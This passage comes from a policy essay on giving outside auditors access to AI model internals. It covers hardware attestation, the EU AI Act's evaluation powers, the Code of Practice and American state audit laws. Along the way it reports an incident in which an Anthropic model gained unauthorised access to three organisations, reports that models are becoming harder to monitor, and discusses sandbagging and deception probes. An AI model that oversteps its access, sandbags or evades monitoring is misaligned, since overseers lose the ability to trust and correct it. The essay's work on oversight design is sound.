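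The processors could combine their statements across many chips, so that an outsider would learn only a summary. Petrie and colleagues focus mainly on agreements between states, and give the example of proving that a developer used less than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. The same design could show that 9,800 of a data centre's 10,000 chips had loaded weights with the audited hash, without revealing what the other 200 were doing. The auditor could then ask about those 200.

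This goes further than today's enclaves, which report on one job on request. It would also address the French cybersecurity agency's concern about people with physical access to the machines, if the case works. But Petrie and colleagues describe a design, not a product, and expect early versions to compromise on security. The reports would cover only chips with the extra processor, so the auditor would need to know that the developer had no chips without one.

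### Updates and surrounding systems

Even if the audited model matches the one in use, the match lasts only until the next update. A hash changes completely whether the developer has corrected one small fault or retrained the model to be far more capable, so the auditor can't use it to decide whether to repeat the work. Huawei's reviewers had the same problem in 2019, when they had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators because Huawei's patches changed so much of the code.

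Brundage and colleagues call for continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk. For model internals, this could mean automatically rerunning the auditor's probes on every new version and calling the auditor back if the scores change. But retraining can change how a model represents things, so a probe fitted to the old version may stop working even if the model's honesty hasn't changed. The auditor would need to refit the probe from time to time.

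A model's behaviour also depends on things outside its weights. The same weights can run as a harmless chatbot or as an agent with a company's passwords, depending on the tools and permissions that staff give the model. The developer can publish hashes of the model's prompts and filters, but not of the web pages an agent will later read or the instructions its users will type. An audit report should therefore state which tools and permissions the model had during the tests, as well as the hash of its weights.

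## What does the law require developers to open?

Most of the access described so far rests on contracts that developers were free to refuse. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a closed model's internals, including its weights. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power. No American law appears to require developers to give access to weights or activations.

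| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | Secrecy rules | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Whatever the evaluation needs, which can include source code and weights | Professional secrecy; protection of business secrets | August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluators the developer engages | Activations, gradients and output scores "as appropriate" | Evaluators agree to protect confidential information | Published July 2025 |
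| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | Data held by very large platforms | Company may object in order to protect trade secrets | October 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | The public and state officials | Safety documents and incident reports | Company may redact trade secrets | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Safety documents and incident reports | Company may redact | January 2027 |
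| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor | Evidence that the company follows the law and its own safety framework | The law sets terms for access and publication | First audits in 2028 |

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as it appeared on the European Commission's *Article 92* page in July 2026, lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. The Office, which is the Commission department that supervises these models, can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. For these evaluations, the Commission may request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons, set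 a deadline and state the fines for refusing.

The article doesn't mention weights, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does. This regulation sets out how evaluations work and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The regulation lists source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is using the model. It doesn't name activations or gradients, but activations are a large part of a running model's state, so using a probe would count as inspecting that state and steering would count as modifying it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

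None of this requires the developer to send anyone a copy of the weights. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access, which could be a terminal in the developer's office, a system for submitting code, or an enclave. It can also set a minimum speed, so that the developer can't offer an interface too slow to use.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. The law therefore provides for the auditor's half of double-blindness, in which the developer can't see the auditor's work, but the Commission would still need a way to check that the logs were off. Switching off all logging would also make it harder to notice a thief using the Commission's account. A sensible compromise would be to keep counting the bytes that leave the system without recording their contents.

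A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

A developer could argue that the regulation goes further than the Act, since an implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but can't add to it. A court would then have to decide whether "technical means and tools" covers weights. The Commission has a reasonable answer, because the Act lets it investigate systemic risks and some of those investigations would be hard to do without access to the model's internals.

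### Experts and their secrets

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. They must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate security, and the EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy binds them even after the appointment ends. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission decides.

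When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert, but the organisations with the most experience of closed models tend to be the ones that developers have engaged. Apollo Research and Goodfire, for example, both have agreements with OpenAI, which the Commission would have to weigh even if it wanted their help with a Google model.

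An expert's tests are less likely to stay secret if the evaluation leads to proceedings for a fine, because the accused developer has a right to see the evidence. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential material removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file but are not allowed to show it to the developer. The Commission's internal documents are exempt from this access, but the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. Evaluators who want to reuse a probe or a set of questions should therefore assume that a successful case could expose it, and keep some tests in reserve.

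### Information requests, but no known evaluations

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

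The EU AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the Hugging Face break-in and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

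These requests matter for access because the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance only after the requested information has proved insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the whole system. The Commission has not announced any evaluation that used access to internals. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to build its capacity to verify developers' claims about themselves.

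Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office is still working out what counts as good access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. Its questions are what access would suit each kind of assessment, when a developer may redact a report, and how to settle disputes over scope, such as the one between Apollo and OpenAI.

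### What counts as "appropriate" access?

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which they may choose whether to sign. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

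That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires independent outside evaluations before a model goes on the market, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, conditions that few new flagship models could meet. The second is for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

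Developers must give evaluators "adequate access", which includes "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and the model's written reasoning. Weights aren't on the list. Developers must also provide enough computing power, engineering support and time. Under the Code, 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, far more than the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

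How much of this an auditor gets depends on the phrase "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code allows three standards of appropriateness: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match these to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a developer could offer only black-box access, call it best practice and still comply with the Code. But it would have to describe that access in a report to the AI Office, which could ask why the evaluators saw no activations.

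The Code's commitments for after release are more specific but don't cover model internals. The developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning. It may not train on their tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing. Its disclosure policy can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would itself increase the risk. A similar limit on redactions would also help OpenAI's assessors.

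A developer could also cite the Code's security rules to refuse auditors direct access. The rules call for background checks on people who might read unreleased weights, limits on output from interfaces, and enclaves "as appropriate". They would be a weaker reason to refuse a probe that runs in an enclave and returns one score per transcript, because that arrangement follows the same rules.

### A right of access for outside researchers

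The Digital Services Act, unlike the AI Act, gives researchers outside government a way to obtain a company's data without relying on its voluntary cooperation. This provision, Article 40, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the outcome and can keep the data secure. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and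 the regulator decides whether to accept it.

The article wouldn't let a researcher run a probe, because it gives access to data and not to the inside of a language model. But its procedure would transfer well to audits of model internals. A developer that refused to release 3,000 activation vectors would have to offer an alternative that answered the auditor's question, such as 3,000 probe scores, and someone other than the developer would judge whether that was enough.

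The same Act requires audits of the platforms themselves. Tlaie and Farrell cite these audits as a precedent, because the auditors can get source code and all relevant data. They also cite the EU's rules for high-risk medical devices, under which outside assessors often review algorithms and training data.

### American laws audit the company

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish information, including a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article on the New York law. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to involve any. A developer that redacts a trade secret must explain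 the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Illinois goes further. SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for access, record-keeping and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that the audits begin in 2028 and that no other state had required them.

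These audits come with a duty for developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework without examining its model. For example, if a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for sandbagging, the auditor can confirm from records that staff ran the test on time and that the right executive saw the result. The company would pass even if the test was too weak to catch a sandbagger like Cedar.

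The developer's framework can affect how deep the audit goes. If it includes a claim that a probe on the model's activations catches 95 percent of deceptive replies, an auditor can't verify this without running the probe or watching someone run it. If the framework covers only written policies, the auditor has little reason to request activations. Developers write their own frameworks, so a law of this kind may reward those who promise things that are easy to document.

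An audit of the company can still find problems that no examination of the model would reveal, such as managers ignoring a failed test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the developer's claims and to judge its systems against outside standards. They warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from a test of one component.

Other states are deciding who may audit AI. In California, AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered people and companies from auditing AI, while SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing. A register could keep out firms that approve anything for a fee, but unless registration is cheap and quick, it could also keep out a university team with a new interpretability method.

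At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a proposal and does not yet require anything of developers. The White House Accord of 2026 is an agreement, not a statute. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards the Accord, so the Accord evidently involves some form of outside assessment. It seems to let the company choose the assessors and decide how much access they get.

### Secrets, exports and lawsuits

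Developers' most common objection is trade secrets, which the law already has ways to handle. Under EU law, disclosing a trade secret is lawful when another law requires it, and the Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential. American law is less settled. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The Court did not require compensation for data Monsanto submitted after the law made clear how the government could use them. An access law should therefore set out its terms in advance and keep the developer's secrets within the audit.

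Charnock and colleagues also note that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a problem that confidentiality agreements don't fully solve. They suggest giving each auditor only the information their role requires, through accounts that expire automatically.

American companies can also object to disclosure laws as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law that made developers publish opinions about their models' dangers might face the same challenge. A confidential inspection requirement should be easier to defend on this point, because the company would have to open a system rather than express a view.

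Export controls are a smaller obstacle if the weights stay where they are. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it said it would rescind the rule. Under such a rule, sending weights to an auditor abroad could need a licence. With remote execution, the auditor would receive only results, although regulators would have to clarify whether large sets of activations counted as part of the model.

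Auditors also face legal risks. A developer might sue an auditor for breaking its terms of use, and accident victims might sue an auditor who approved the model. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that protect good-faith auditors who follow established practice, while ensuring that someone remains liable for harm. Without those conditions, an auditor could approve a model without examining it and face no liability. The Code's ban on retaliation provides part of this protection, but it binds only the companies that signed it.

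### Should access be compulsory?

Voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because developers with something to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. Even a willing developer may hesitate to pay for audits and delay a release if its rivals don't. A legal duty would impose the same expense and delay on all of them. It would also let auditors report problems without risking their future access.

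The industry objects mainly to the burden. Slaughter and May report that some technology trade bodies called the Code's external risk assessments "burdensome", and some companies argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing. Internal tests cost less and carry less risk of leaks, but the developer's own staff can't provide the independence the public wants from an audit.

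A better objection is that nobody has agreed on what a rigorous audit involves. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that they may achieve no more with a million documents than with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and such experts are scarce. A law requiring a probe study of every model could produce many poor studies, along with certificates that the public would trust too much.

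Tlaie and Farrell accept that the profession is immature but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that early decisions will become industry norms and that weak norms are hard to reform later. They would start with the highest-stakes uses or the most advanced models, which would also make the best use of the few people who can do the work.

A regulator that used compulsory access to collect copies of several companies' weights would also become a new target for thieves, and developers have little guidance on that risk. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) mapped the dangers of different kinds of access for evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not for regulators. The Commission can avoid most of the risk by using its power to examine models on the developer's own machines.

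The case for requiring developers to give access is therefore stronger than the case for requiring any particular test. Legislators can decide who may request access, how quickly the developer must respond and who resolves disputes, and let people who know the model choose between probing its internals and prompting it. The EU has done much of this for its own officials. It could extend the right to accredited outside auditors through a procedure like the one for platform data, with a regulator, not the developer, deciding which requests are reasonable.
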